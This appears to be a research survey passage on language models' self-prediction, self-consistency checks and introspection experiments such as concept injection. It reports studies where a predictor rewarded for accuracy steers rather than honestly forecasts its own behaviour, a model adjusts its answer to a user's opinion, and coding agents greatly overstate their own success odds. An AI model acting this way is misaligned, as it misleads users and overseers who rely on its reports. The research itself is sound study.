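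Random forecasts can handle jumps in a weaker sense, by being right on average. Suppose a predictor tosses a coin to choose between 0.49 and 0.51 for the model that jumps at 0.5. The model says "yes" after 0.49 and "no" after 0.51. The average forecast is 0.5 and the model says "yes" half the time, although each forecast is badly wrong.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that learning algorithms can always find forecasts that are right on average, even within many different groups of cases. The algorithms only need to observe the outcomes, which must be bounded. The result holds no matter how many jumps there are in how outcomes respond to forecasts. But Perdomo also showed that such forecasts can be useless, explaining none of the variation in outcomes. The coin-toss forecasts are nearly this uninformative. They are always near 0.5,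 even though anyone who knows the model's rule and sees the forecast can tell exactly what the model will answer.

### Accurate forecasts and honest ones

Even if there is a consistent forecast, a predictor that we reward for accuracy may learn to give a different one. Suppose a model is more likely to say "yes" when it sees a high forecast, with R(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p. The only consistent forecast is 0.6. We score the predictor by the squared difference between its forecast and the outcome, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, so that lower scores are better. The expected score is

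R(p) · (1 − p)² + (1 − R(p)) · p² = 0.3 − 0.1p.

The expected squared error is 0.24 for the consistent forecast, but only 0.20 for a forecast of 1. The predictor does best by forecasting "yes" with certainty, although the model will then say "yes" only 80 per cent of the time. This false forecast scores better because it makes the model's behaviour more predictable.

The squared difference is a strictly proper scoring rule, so reporting the true probability gives the best expected score when the forecast doesn't influence the outcome. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) proves that for every such rule there are cases where the only consistent forecast is not the best-scoring one. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never consistent. Training a model to predict its own behaviour while it can see its predictions may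 therefore teach it to influence that behaviour rather than forecast it honestly. Keeping the predictions out of the predicted runs would remove this incentive, unless the model can work them out another way.

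## Can a model check that its own outputs are consistent?

Checking an output that already exists can't change it, so the paradoxes of prediction don't arise. "Consistent" can mean at least four things here. A transcript can match what the model would produce. A model's statement about what it would answer can match its actual answer. An explanation such as "I would have said no if the house were smaller" can prove correct when someone makes that change. Repeated answers to the same question can agree with one another. These checks need very different amounts of computation, and a model can pass any of them even if its answers are wrong.

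### Checking a finished transcript

Suppose a model has replied to a prompt x with the tokens y1 to yT, always choosing the most probable one. To verify the transcript, we have to check for every i that

yi = f(x, y1, …, yi−1).

Producing the transcript took T passes in sequence, but checking it does not, because all the tokens are already there:

1. Build a separate circuit for each i that computes f(x, y1, …, yi−1). As Li and colleagues show, a single constant bounds the depth of all these circuits, however much text comes before token i.
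2. Compare each result with the token yi in the transcript, which takes a few more levels.
3. Use one AND gate to test whether all T comparisons succeeded.

If T is polynomial in n, so is the number of gates, and the whole check is in TC0. The 40-layer network in the earlier example had a circuit depth of 843. Writing 1,000 tokens with it takes up to 843,000 sequential levels, while checking them takes only a few more than 843.

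An ordinary pass over the finished text already computes all T predictions, because positions can't read later tokens. Speculative decoding checks drafts this way. But the predictions appear at the top layer, and software outside the network compares them with the text. To make the comparison itself in the same pass, the network would need about two more layers, one where each position fetches the previous position's prediction and compares it with its own token, and one where the last position counts the mismatches. A copy with these layers added could do this, but the original has no layers left, except for tokens whose predictions settle before the top layer. The original could still go through the transcript again in writing.

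When a model samples its outputs, the checker has no single correct token to compare with, because nearly every token has some probability. If someone recorded the random numbers, the checker can treat them as part of the input and proceed as before. Without them, it can compute the probability of each token in the text in parallel and add the logarithms, which a constant-depth circuit can also do. The total is only statistical evidence. A genuine text of 1,000 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a total probability of about 10^-301, so a tiny probability doesn't mean that someone else wrote the text. Comparing the average surprise per token with the average that the model's own distributions imply is more informative. A text made up only of the most probable tokens would then stand out as too predictable.

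A transcript can pass this check and still contain mistakes. If a model tracking the five cups makes an error at move 400 and continues from the wrong order, recomputing its tokens reproduces the error. To find it, we have to compare each written order with the previous order and the move between them. These comparisons can also run in parallel, although no fixed number of layers can always find the last order directly unless TC0 equals NC1. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) draws a similar contrast for chains of deductions. If rules can have several conditions, like the eligibility rules, no log-precision transformer of fixed depth can always construct a valid chain in one pass unless TC0 equals P. Verifying an existing chain is easier because each line depends only on a rule and earlier lines.

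Checking whether the statements in a text contradict one another can be much harder. "The meeting is on Monday or Tuesday", "It isn't on Monday" and "It isn't on Tuesday" can't all be true, although any two of them can. If the statements are all facts and if-then rules like the eligibility rules, the problem is Horn-SAT, which is P-complete. If they can combine "and", "or" and "not" freely, the problem is NP-complete, and no chain of thought of polynomial length can settle every case unless P equals NP.

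These checks don't test self-prediction, because the model already has the output it is checking. A model could pass all of them and still be unable to predict its outputs before producing them.

### Recognizing one's own answer

Chen, Phang and colleagues (2023), in *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs*, introduced the term "hypothetical consistency" to mean that a model's prediction of its answer matches its actual answer. If G(x) is the model's reply to x, and q(x) is a prompt asking what that whole reply would be, then hypothetical consistency requires G(q(x)) to mean the same as G(x).

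The researchers used a multiple-choice test. They took the openings of 400 everyday dialogues and of 400 Wikipedia articles too recent for the models' training data, and recorded how four GPT-3 models continued them. They then gave each model an opening with five possible continuations of one to six words: its own, those of the three other models, and the original text. After one to ten worked examples, the model had to pick its own. In one illustration, about a quilt with celebrities' autographs, the strongest model has to choose "notable figures whose" over options such as "signatures include abolitionists".

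The three smaller models did no better than the 20 per cent expected from guessing. The largest, davinci-003, scored 26 to 31 per cent on Wikipedia and 30 to 37 per cent on the dialogues. GPT-4, tested with its own continuations instead of davinci-003's, reached 59.9 per cent on the dialogues when the options had six words.

The TC0 limit doesn't explain these failures. The options are already written, so the model only has to check them, and writing six words would take only a few passes anyway. But most options come after other options instead of directly after the opening, so the network can't simply rely on its ordinary pass. It has to work out how well each option would have followed the opening.

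High scores are also ambiguous, because GPT-4 was compared with much weaker models. It could often have succeeded by picking the most fluent option or by picking up its own style from the worked examples, and an outsider could do both. Chen and colleagues did not include the kind of cross-prediction control that Binder and colleagues later used. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) examined contradictions between a model's answers to simple problems in low-dimensional space, and proposed ways to measure and repair them automatically.

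Hypothetical consistency does not depend on whether a model's answers are true. A model that replied "Paris" to every prompt, including prompts about its own replies, would be perfectly consistent.

Chen and colleagues also tested compositional consistency, which is more closely tied to correctness. A model first answers part of a problem, such as 2 × 3 in (2 × 3) + (6 / 2). The researchers then substitute its answer into the original problem, giving 6 + (6 / 2), and check whether the model gives the same result for both versions. GPT-4 and davinci-003 were consistent less than half the time on arithmetic and less than 65 per cent of the time on turning geography questions into database queries. In 90 per cent of the arithmetic failures, the model answered the part correctly but gave different final results for the two versions.

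On arithmetic, consistency and correctness rose together across the models, partly because the definition of consistency requires the answer to the part to be correct. A model that always computes 2 × 3 as 7, and therefore answers 10 both times, counts as inconsistent, even though its mistake would be quite easy to predict.

### Explanations that contain a prediction

Suppose a model rates a patient at high risk of heart disease and explains that it would have said "low risk" if the patient's blood pressure had been 110. This is a self-prediction, and anyone can test it by entering 110 in a new conversation.

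Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on explanations of this type in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*. They used three tables, each listing every combination of values for a few features. One table has 1,600 houses that differ in floor area and in the number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. Each model first judged every row, for example whether a house would cost more than $1.5 million, so the researchers knew exactly where its answers changed. The model then had to edit each row so that its own judgement would flip.

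With no further conditions, the edits nearly always worked but were much larger than necessary. When o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, had to turn a cheaper house into an expensive one, it chose the largest house in the table 46 per cent of the time. Anyone who knows that big houses cost more could do the same, so success doesn't require self-knowledge.

When asked for the smallest edit that would work, the models usually made edits that were too small. On a table where they judged people's incomes from age and education, the average success rate fell from 97 to 36 per cent. Across all models and tables, they found a smallest possible edit only 14.9 per cent of the time.

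Mayne and colleagues looked for simpler explanations. Unstable judgements were not the main cause, since 91.4 per cent of Llama 3.3 70B's failed edits on the income table still failed under all 50 rewordings of the question. Difficulty measuring the size of an edit was not the main cause either, since o3 did this without error in a separate test. In the 30 DeepSeek-R1 70B chains of thought they read, the model never tried to predict its own judgement and reasoned as if another system would be judging the houses.

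They then gave this model a six-step plan for proposing an edit, predicting its own judgement and adjusting the edit. The success rate on the house table rose only from 21.44 to 23.34 per cent, and the successful edits were slightly further from the smallest possible edit.

A lack of depth probably doesn't explain the failure, because the model could reason in writing. Floor area has only 20 values in the table, so if the model changed nothing else, it could find where its judgement flips in about five trials by halving the range each time. This works only if its trial judgements match its real ones, and Mayne and colleagues noticed that the two often differed. The researchers point out that ordinary training never rewards a model for predicting what it would do in a separate conversation.

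### Training on the effects of edits

Two studies from 2026 added such a reward. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained models to write reasoning from which another model can predict how they would answer a changed question. With planted cues, the method works like this:

1. The model answers a question that includes a cue, such as the opinion of a Stanford professor, and answers it again without the cue.
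2. Another model, the simulator, reads the question with the cue, the model's reasoning and its answer. It then predicts the answer without the cue.
3. If the simulator is wrong, the model rewrites its reasoning until the simulator gets it right, with at most ten attempts.
4. Training makes the helpful reasoning more likely and the misleading reasoning less likely.

The researchers scored how well the simulator detected whether a cue had influenced an answer, counting both the influences it detected and the false alarms it avoided. For gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, training raised this score by 31 to 48 points on four datasets. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the simulator detected 12 per cent of the influences before training and 87 per cent afterwards, with false alarms below 3 per cent. Instructions to reason faithfully helped much less than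 training.

When the changed question was a related one written by a language model, for instance with "most" turned into "least", the simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, this gain came from answers that had become easier to predict without the reasoning. In tests on Qwen3-235B, the score for cues that argued against an answer rose only from 53 to 57, while the score for cues that argued for an answer rose from 34 to 72.

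A trained model can make itself predictable by writing out its reasoning. In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last doughnut, and adds that the answer is probably no. The model reasons that eating it would typically count as unacceptable, writes that it will adjust to the user's view, and answers "no". The reasoning contains the answer the model gives when the user offers no opinion, so the simulator only has to read it. The limits on a single pass don't apply here, because the model predicts itself by thinking aloud.

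Karvonen and colleagues asked for a one-word prediction instead, and trained on behaviour that occurred without planted cues. In their method, CHIVE, an investigator model looks for surprising replies to real users' prompts and tests possible causes by editing the prompts. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 replies when the function's parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". During training, a model is given one of its own replies and must predict whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. The correct answer is "yes" if the edit changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and "no" if it changed it by at most 15.

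After training Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 such questions and Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000, the researchers tested both models on planted hints, which the training had not targeted. Each model had to say whether removing the hint would change its answer. The table shows how often it said "yes" when removing the hint would change the answer, then how often it said "yes" when it would not. Claude Opus 4.8 answered the same questions from the transcript alone.

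| Model and type of hint | Before training | After training | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 100% / 100% | 82% / 9% | 67% / 12% |
| Qwen3-8B, hint in exam question | 99% / 99% | 83% / 53% | 75% / 10% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 0% / 0% | 11% / 0% | 32% / 3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, hint in exam question | 19% / 1% | 45% / 1% | 62% / 3% |

Before training, the small model answered "yes" almost every time and the large one hardly ever did, so their answers gave little information about their own behaviour. Training improved both, but the only result better than Opus's was the small model's on users' opinions. On new cases from the CHIVE method, the trained models performed about as well as Opus.

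The researchers also trained the models to explain their behaviour in free text. This helped weak models predict the effects of edits but misled strong ones, because the explanations confidently named specific causes that were often wrong.

These predictions showed no sign of privileged access when Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B predicted each other, but *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* had found privileged access in the same two models when it tested them on planted hints. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be fragile. Another possibility is that the questions are so varied that both models are still learning the target's general habits, and inside information would help only once they had learned them.

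A correct prediction about an edit is therefore useful to the reader whether or not it rests on self-knowledge, but it doesn't show whether the original answer was right. For example, Gemma's account of the function is wrong even if someone explains the mistake perfectly.

### What a majority vote adds

Researchers also use "self-consistency" for a method of sampling a model's answer to the same question many times and taking the most common one. This adds little sequential computation because the samples can run in parallel, each with its own random numbers as input. For yes-or-no questions, one majority gate can combine the answers, so if a single sample needs a circuit of depth d, the whole procedure needs depth d + 1. With more than two answers, a few more levels can count the votes and compare the totals.

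For this reason, a vote over short chains of thought can't replace a long one. Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) proved this in *Let Me Think!* for the task of deciding which of two nodes is connected to a starting node in a graph made of two separate parts. A transformer can solve this task with one chain of thought of polynomial length. If the chains have constant length, a majority vote over any polynomial number of them can't reliably beat guessing, unless TC0 contains every problem in L. L is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory proportional to log n, and *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* reports that it is believed to be significantly more powerful than TC0.

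Mirtaheri and colleagues calculated how many steps are necessary in a simplified model where each step of reasoning looks up the neighbours of one place. If the two parts are paths of length L, L − 1 look-ups are enough. With (L − 2)/2 or fewer, the accuracy is exactly one half, and voting among several attempts does not improve it.

Majority voting helps even when each sample is right only slightly more often than not. If samples are independent and each is right with probability 0.6, the majority vote of 101 samples is right about 98 per cent of the time. If each is right with probability 1/2 + γ, the number of samples needed for a fixed accuracy grows in proportion to 1/γ².

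Xu and Sato (2025), in *To CoT or To Loop?*, extended this from single answers to probabilities. Suppose a model writes some reasoning and then gives a probability for every possible next token. With probability at least 1/2 + γ, the reasoning leads to good estimates, meaning that their cross-entropy loss (a measure of prediction error) is at most α. We sample N pieces of reasoning independently and take the median of the N estimates for each token. If V is the size of the vocabulary and

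N ≥ (2/γ²) · log(V/δ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every median is within a constant times √α of the correct probability. For γ = 0.1, a vocabulary of 50,000 and δ = 0.01, about 3,100 samples are enough, using natural logarithms.

The median works because the middle estimate lies between two good ones whenever more than half of the estimates are good. For example, the estimates 0.29, 0.30, 0.31, 0.95 and 0 have a median of 0.30 but a mean of 0.37.

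The condition on the loss is strict because cross-entropy can never be lower than the entropy of the correct distribution, which is about 0.69 nats for a fair coin toss. So α can be small only when the next token is nearly certain, unless we redefine the loss to count only the part above this minimum.

Xu and Sato also proved that an efficient algorithm can use a model with small enough α to draw solutions to a problem almost uniformly at random. Each partial solution must leave a smaller problem of the same kind, as when colouring a map one country at a time. In that example, the correct probability of a colour for the next country is the fraction of valid ways to finish the map that give the country that colour.

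Xu and Sato's *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) shows that, for some problems, a chain of thought with randomly sampled tokens can estimate the number of solutions more accurately than any reasoning without random choices can. This assumes that some counting problems of this kind have efficient randomized approximations but no efficient deterministic ones. Many complexity theorists expect that randomness can always be removed from efficient algorithms, which would make the assumption false.

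All these guarantees hold for a question only if the model is more likely to answer it correctly than incorrectly. Independent samples from one model share its weights and the prompt, so a majority vote tends to select whichever answer the model is most likely to give. Suppose a model answers ten yes-or-no questions and is right with probability 0.9 on six of them and 0.2 on the other four. A single sample is right 62 per cent of the time on average. With many samples, the vote gets the six questions right and the four wrong, so accuracy falls to 60 per cent.

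In *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (2022), a language model had to prove statements about invented categories in five steps. A vote over 40 samples, weighted by their probabilities, produced a valid proof 56 per cent of the time, not significantly more than the 54.5 per cent without voting. In the failures the researchers inspected, the model gave the wrong proof a higher probability than the right one, so more samples would not have helped.

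Agreement between samples is better evidence of what the model will answer than of what is true. If 95 of 100 samples give the same answer, the next one probably will too. A simple program can make this forecast by counting the answers, so the forecast doesn't require self-knowledge. To use agreement as evidence of correctness, we need to know how often majorities of that size have been right on similar questions with known answers.

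## What do depth limits say about claims that models introspect?

A model that introspects can report on its own internal states, such as an answer it has computed but not yet written. Zhang and colleagues argue that a transformer cannot truly do this in a single pass, and they base the argument on the TC0 bound:

1. To introspect, a system has to simulate itself.
2. It must be able to simulate its own self-simulation too, and so on to any depth.
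3. A single pass is in TC0, so it cannot carry out unlimited recursion.
4. A single pass therefore cannot introspect.

Some critics accept that a chain of thought adds repetition, but object that the model then works on its written tokens, not on a description of how its weights process information.

The argument depends on what "to any depth" means. If it means endless nesting, no computer can introspect either, because the simulation never ends. If it means as many levels as a question requires, the argument is sound for some questions. The nested questions about shuffled cups are an example, unless TC0 equals NC1. But any fixed number of levels, such as two or ten, fits within TC0.

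Zhang and colleagues' own formal construction doesn't need unlimited nesting. They use Kleene's theorem to build a program that simulates itself for at most T steps. They explain that this limit is essential because their version of the theorem applies only to computations that always finish. If T is fixed, a constant-depth circuit can run the simulation, so the TC0 bound matters only if T grows with the input.

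The definition is strict because it is meant to identify when an AI system could keep improving itself, which might require a description of every part the system could change. Reporting a state is a much smaller task. For example, people can notice that they are hungry without simulating their own brains.

Zhang and colleagues also cite a preliminary study in which models gave more contradictory answers to paradoxes such as the liar's ("this sentence is false"), but they treat the result as only suggestive. The result is weak evidence about depth, because the liar's sentence has no consistent truth value that a deeper network could find.

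### Reading a state instead of simulating it

A network can report a state without simulating itself if the state already exists and a later part of the network can read it. Whether it can depends on where the state is. In a 40-layer transformer, information can travel in three ways:

- Up through the layers. Each layer adds its result to the vector it receives, so higher layers at the same position can read what lower ones wrote, unless something has overwritten it.
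- Forward through the text. Attention in layer 26 can read what layer 25 produced at every earlier token. Software normally stores this information, so later tokens use what the network actually computed at the time.
- From the top back to the bottom. Here the only route is the chosen token.

Hidden information therefore never moves to a lower layer. If a state appears at layer 25 over the tenth token, the computation at the eleventh token can use it in layer 26 and store a result there, which the computation at the twelfth can use in layer 27. After 15 layers the information reaches the top, even if the text continues for another thousand tokens. To process it further, the model has to express it in the text it outputs.

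A model can therefore read a concept or an already determined answer in a middle layer and have several layers left to describe it. A state near the top can still influence the next token, but few layers remain to describe it. The model cannot read its final output distribution. If it wrote "Paris", it can report that "London" was its second choice only if that was already recognizable in a lower layer, or if it computes the prediction again. It also cannot read its weights or its temperature setting, although it can estimate the temperature from the text.

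In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping (2026) trained mixture-of-experts models to report several such states. These models contain parallel sub-networks called experts. One question was which expert layer 17 had ranked highest for the word "cat". In a model with 256 experts per layer, a random guess is right one time in 256. The correct answers came from the same pass that the model was learning to describe, and training gave less weight to questions that could be answered from a simple table of usual answers.

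The models learned to name the expert, and also the most probable next token other than the one that followed. They did not learn to report the leading expert's share of the total weight. When two experts were almost tied and tiny numerical differences decided between them, the models could name one of the two but could not identify which was chosen. They may therefore estimate the choice from the information that led to it, without reading the choice itself.

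An experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, gives more direct evidence that models use their earlier internal vectors when processing later tokens. Lindsey made Claude Opus 4.1 answer a question with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called it an accident. When Lindsey added a vector representing "bread" to the model's internal vectors for the text before the answer, the model accepted the word as intentional more often, although the text was the same. Adding the vector after the answer had no such effect. If the model had worked out its intention from the words alone, changing its earlier vectors would have made no difference.

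This worked best slightly more than halfway up the network. Later tokens can read a state at that depth and still have many layers left to compare it with the word.

### What counts as introspection?

Even a model that can read its own states might not be introspecting, depending on the definition. Under the loosest definition, from *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025), a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process connects that state or mechanism to the report.

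Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The model claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it cannot do. They conclude that it was imitating human writers rather than introspecting. But they count as introspection a case in which Gemini 1.0 Pro correctly inferred from its consistent, focused recent responses that its temperature was low. The temperature affected the report through those responses, so the two are causally connected.

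Song and colleagues, in their work on temperature settings, object with a comparison. A person who wakes up and is shown a thermometer reading taken while they slept can correctly report a fever, but so could anyone else who saw the reading. They therefore require introspection to be more reliable than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. Only the amount of computation counts, so faster hardware makes no difference.

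Their experiments suggest that models judge their own temperature by the style of the text they wrote. They asked four models for factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), at temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always called their temperature high after a crazy sentence and low after a factual one, whatever the actual setting.

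Whether self-simulation meets the cost criterion depends on what the outsider may do. Suppose a model predicts the second letter of its reply to x by computing the reply internally. If an outsider can send x to the model and read the reply, the outsider's method takes no more computation and is at least as reliable, so self-simulation doesn't qualify. Song and colleagues let the outsider prompt the model when they discuss temperature. But they also cite Binder and colleagues' result as evidence of privileged access, and in that study the outsider was a different model that could not run the target.

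Predicting the end of a long chain of thought would be different. If an ordinary run takes 1,000 passes and the model can reliably predict its conclusion in one, an outsider who runs the model needs far more computation than the model does. The prediction would then meet the computational criterion for introspection, provided that we count a future answer as an internal state and that no classifier does equally well with little computation. However, depth limits can prevent this kind of prediction. The model can avoid the depth limit by thinking aloud, but it then needs about as many passes as the outsider.

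*Can LLMs Introspect?*, by Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, sets two conditions for a model's report to count as introspection. The report must depend on internal states beyond what the input alone provides, which the paper calls privileged access. It must also come from a second-order computation, one that represents something about another representation, such as "my answer was a guess".

They found that some earlier experiments fail to meet even the privileged-access condition. In one, models had to predict labels that summarize how strongly their internal vectors favoured a remembered fact over a false claim in the prompt. Gemma 3 27B was right 48 per cent of the time. A simple classifier reached 57 per cent using only the initial vectors for two names, such as "France" and "Rome". The model may therefore have reached its correct answers by recognizing something about the names, such as how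 common they are.

Unless someone intervenes, the input and the weights fully determine every internal vector, and an outsider with both can compute them all. So in practice, privileged access has to mean that no simple method recovers the answer from the input, not that the state is impossible to derive from it.

Similar cues may explain reports that models can control their internal states. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) removed these cues by making models repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns. After each turn, the model received a score computed from its internal vectors and had to try to raise it without being told what it measured. Four models showed small effects, but not consistently across models and datasets.

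Lindsey's definition of introspection has four criteria. The model's report must be accurate, it must depend causally on the state it describes, and that influence must not pass through the model's written output. The model must also internally represent the state as its own, not simply turn it into words. Lindsey prefers to call Binder and colleagues' result self-modelling and to keep "introspection" for access to current states.

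Applied to two of the cases above, the definitions give different verdicts:

| Definition | Predicting a second letter by self-simulation | Judging temperature from one's own text |
|---|---|---|
| Comșa and Shanahan | Introspection | Introspection, if correct |
| Song and colleagues | Not if outsiders may run the model | Not introspection |
| *Can LLMs Introspect?* | Privileged access, but not second-order | Not introspection |
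| *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* | Self-modelling | Not introspection |

None of these definitions requires nesting to any depth. Even a representation of a representation is only one level up.

### Can models notice an injected concept?

To test introspection on current states, Lindsey needed a state that the text would not reveal. The solution was concept injection, the same method as in the "bread" experiment:

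1. Record the model's internal vector at the end of the prompt "Tell me about bread", and subtract the average vector for other words. The difference represents "bread".
2. Tell the model that researchers may inject thoughts into it, and ask whether it detects one and what it is about.
3. Add the "bread" vector in one layer while the model reads the question and replies.

A trial counted as a success if the model reported an injected thought, named the concept, and noticed the thought before writing the word. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials when the concept was injected at the best strength, about two thirds of the way up the network. Without an injection, none of the production models gave a false alarm in 100 trials, so their true false-alarm rate is probably below 3 per cent. Some versions that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals gave many false alarms. Base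 models, which have had only their initial training on text, succeeded no more often than they gave false alarms.

Naming the injected concept is unsurprising, since adding a vector for "bread" makes a model more likely to say "bread". Detecting the injection is harder, because the network has to compute whether its state fits the context and then use a mismatch to answer "yes".

With injections in later layers, Opus 4.1 sometimes noticed only after writing the word. In one reply it denied detecting anything, described its mental state as its "typical amphitheaters", and then remarked that this was odd. This fits the way information travels. Too few layers may have remained above the injection for the network to notice the concept, but once the word was in the text, the next pass could process it from the bottom layer. (The injection continued during the reply, so this is only a possible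 explanation.)

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces how the 62-layer Gemma 3 27B detects injected concepts. The model detected about 39 per cent of concepts injected at layer 37, with no false alarms. The researchers broke the network's computations down into features, which respond to particular patterns. By default, a group of "gate" features in layers 45 to 61 promotes the answer "no". An injected concept activates many other features, mostly in the layers just after the injection, and these suppress the gates. Resetting the gates to their normal activity reduced detection from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. Copying their suppressed state into runs without an injection made the model report an injection up to 25 per cent of the time.

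The most important gate is in layer 45, only eight layers above the injection, so detection doesn't need much depth. A lack of depth also can't explain most of the failures, because two changes that added no layers raised detection. When the researchers removed the direction in the model's vectors that leads it to refuse requests, detection of weaker injections rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent. Adding a single trained vector raised detection by about 75 percentage points on new concepts, without more false alarms.

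The ability also depends on training. The base version of Gemma reported an injection about 42 per cent of the time whether or not there was one. OLMo 3.1 32B reported injections more often when they were present than when they were absent only after it was trained on pairs of better and worse answers. Training on good answers alone did not have this effect.

### What do models actually detect?

A "yes" could just mean that the injection makes the model more likely to agree with anything. Lindsey tested for this with unrelated questions that the model normally answers "no" and found no increase in "yes" answers. But more closely matched questions gave a less clear result.

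*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models. Among coherent replies, Qwen3-235B detected between 3.6 and 53.9 per cent of injections, depending on the layer, and Llama 3.1 405B between 4.3 and 31.7 per cent. Neither model raised a false alarm, but there were so few control trials that the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 10 per cent for Qwen (30 trials) and 6 per cent for Llama (50 trials).

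At many layers, the models were just as likely to say "yes" when asked whether someone had injected a thought into another model. Even at one of the better layers, Qwen claimed in 29 per cent of cases to feel that it had hands. At the better layers, the models still said "yes" to these questions less often than to the original one, so a tendency to say "yes" explains some of the detections but not all.

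The models were also poor at identifying the injected concept. Qwen named the right one in at most 13.9 per cent of replies at any layer, and 74.8 per cent of its wrong guesses were "apple". When the researchers stopped the injection before the reply began, detection hardly changed, but the model mentioned the concept much less often at later layers. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply, and correct ones came after about 43 words for one injection layer. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. The models may name the right concept only because the injection keeps pushing them towards it. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) also reports that models detect injections far more reliably than they identify the injected concept.

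Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel tested whether models detect the injection itself. They added a condition in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept, but did not change its internal vectors. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B had detected real injections with few false alarms, but they often reported an injection here too. When the researchers offered "text manipulation" as a separate answer, Llama performed near chance, and Qwen mostly said that nothing had happened. *Can LLMs Introspect?* concludes that the original results may reflect sensitivity to anything irregular. This control covers only open models, because outsiders could not inject concepts into Claude.

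Asking where an injection occurred avoids some of these problems. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) explains that a model can't locate a disturbance just by noticing a general difference between disturbed and undisturbed inputs. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave models ten labelled tokens and injected a concept at one of them or at none. The model had to give the label of the affected token or answer "none". The researchers scored only the first token of the reply, so the model could not infer the injection from what it had already written. Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10 per cent of the time.

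| Model | Correct position | Correct "none" without injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

These figures are averages over six ways of labelling the tokens, and the results varied widely between them. With digits in random order, Llama reported an injection in 87 per cent of the trials that had none. The researchers also selected the 300 concepts that each model located best, so the figures are probably higher than for typical concepts.

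Simple explanations don't account for the results. Accuracy was below chance when the researchers injected random vectors of the same size, and it stayed low when they put the concept's name in the text without injecting anything. They also found one or two attention heads in each model that help select the position. These heads attend most to the token just after the altered one, which presumably already carries information about the change. When the researchers redirected this attention to another candidate, that candidate usually became the most common answer.

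Zou and colleagues argue that anomaly detection and introspection are not mutually exclusive. In their view, detecting an internal change is introspective if the report depends on the change by a route that doesn't pass through the model's output, and if the report is not a direct translation of the change into an answer. To support the last point, they reset a separate group of heads that affect whether the model reports anything. This suppressed the report even when the heads that select the position still carried the right location, so there is at least one further step between the altered state and the answer.

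Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel would still want evidence that this step represents the state as the model's own. They describe a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size of a vector exceeds a threshold. The rule could be very accurate without monitoring anything in their sense. It needs only a few circuit levels, and a mechanism that does represent its own states might not need many more. Both could fit in the layers between the injection and the reply, so we can't tell which one a model uses by counting layers.

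## Can models forecast how they will behave in realistic tasks?

A model that books flights or repairs software acts in many steps, and after each one it learns something new, such as the contents of a file or a customer's reply. If a1, a2, … are its actions and o1, o2, … are the observations that follow them, each action is

ai = G(x, a1, o1, …, ai−1, oi−1),

where x is the original task. At the start, none of the observations exists yet, so even a perfect simulation of the model has to guess them.

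Suppose an airline's AI agent refuses a refund that policy forbids twice but grants it on the third request, and 30 per cent of customers ask three times. The best forecast for a single conversation is "no refund", which will be wrong 30 per cent of the time however many layers the forecasting network has. The network can forecast the overall refund rate exactly, but only if it has data on how many customers ask three times.

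A model may therefore mispredict its own behavior because it lacks information or because it lacks depth, and researchers can partly distinguish these causes by experiment. If the model lacks information, its forecasts should improve when it can inspect its surroundings or see how the task is going. If it lacks depth, they should improve when it can reason in writing first. If neither helps much, the model has probably never learned to predict itself.

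### Forecasting success, cost and time

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three coding agents 100 software repairs that often involved several files. Before each attempt, another copy of the same model read the code and estimated the chance of success. It could open any file but not run or change anything. The estimates separated successes from failures with an AUC of 0.62 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.64 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.53 for Gemini 3 Pro. Guessing gives 0.5.

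These forecasters could read the code and reason over several steps, so a lack of depth in a single pass can't easily explain their poor results. More information didn't reliably help. Copies that reviewed the finished repair had AUCs of 0.51 to 0.58, slightly lower than before the attempt, although the differences are within the margin of error. These reviewers were also far too optimistic, with GPT predicting a 73 per cent success rate on average when the true rate was 35 per cent, and Gemini predicting 77 per cent when it was 22 per cent. Copies that watched an attempt in progress became less confident as it went on, but by about the same amount whether it succeeded or failed.

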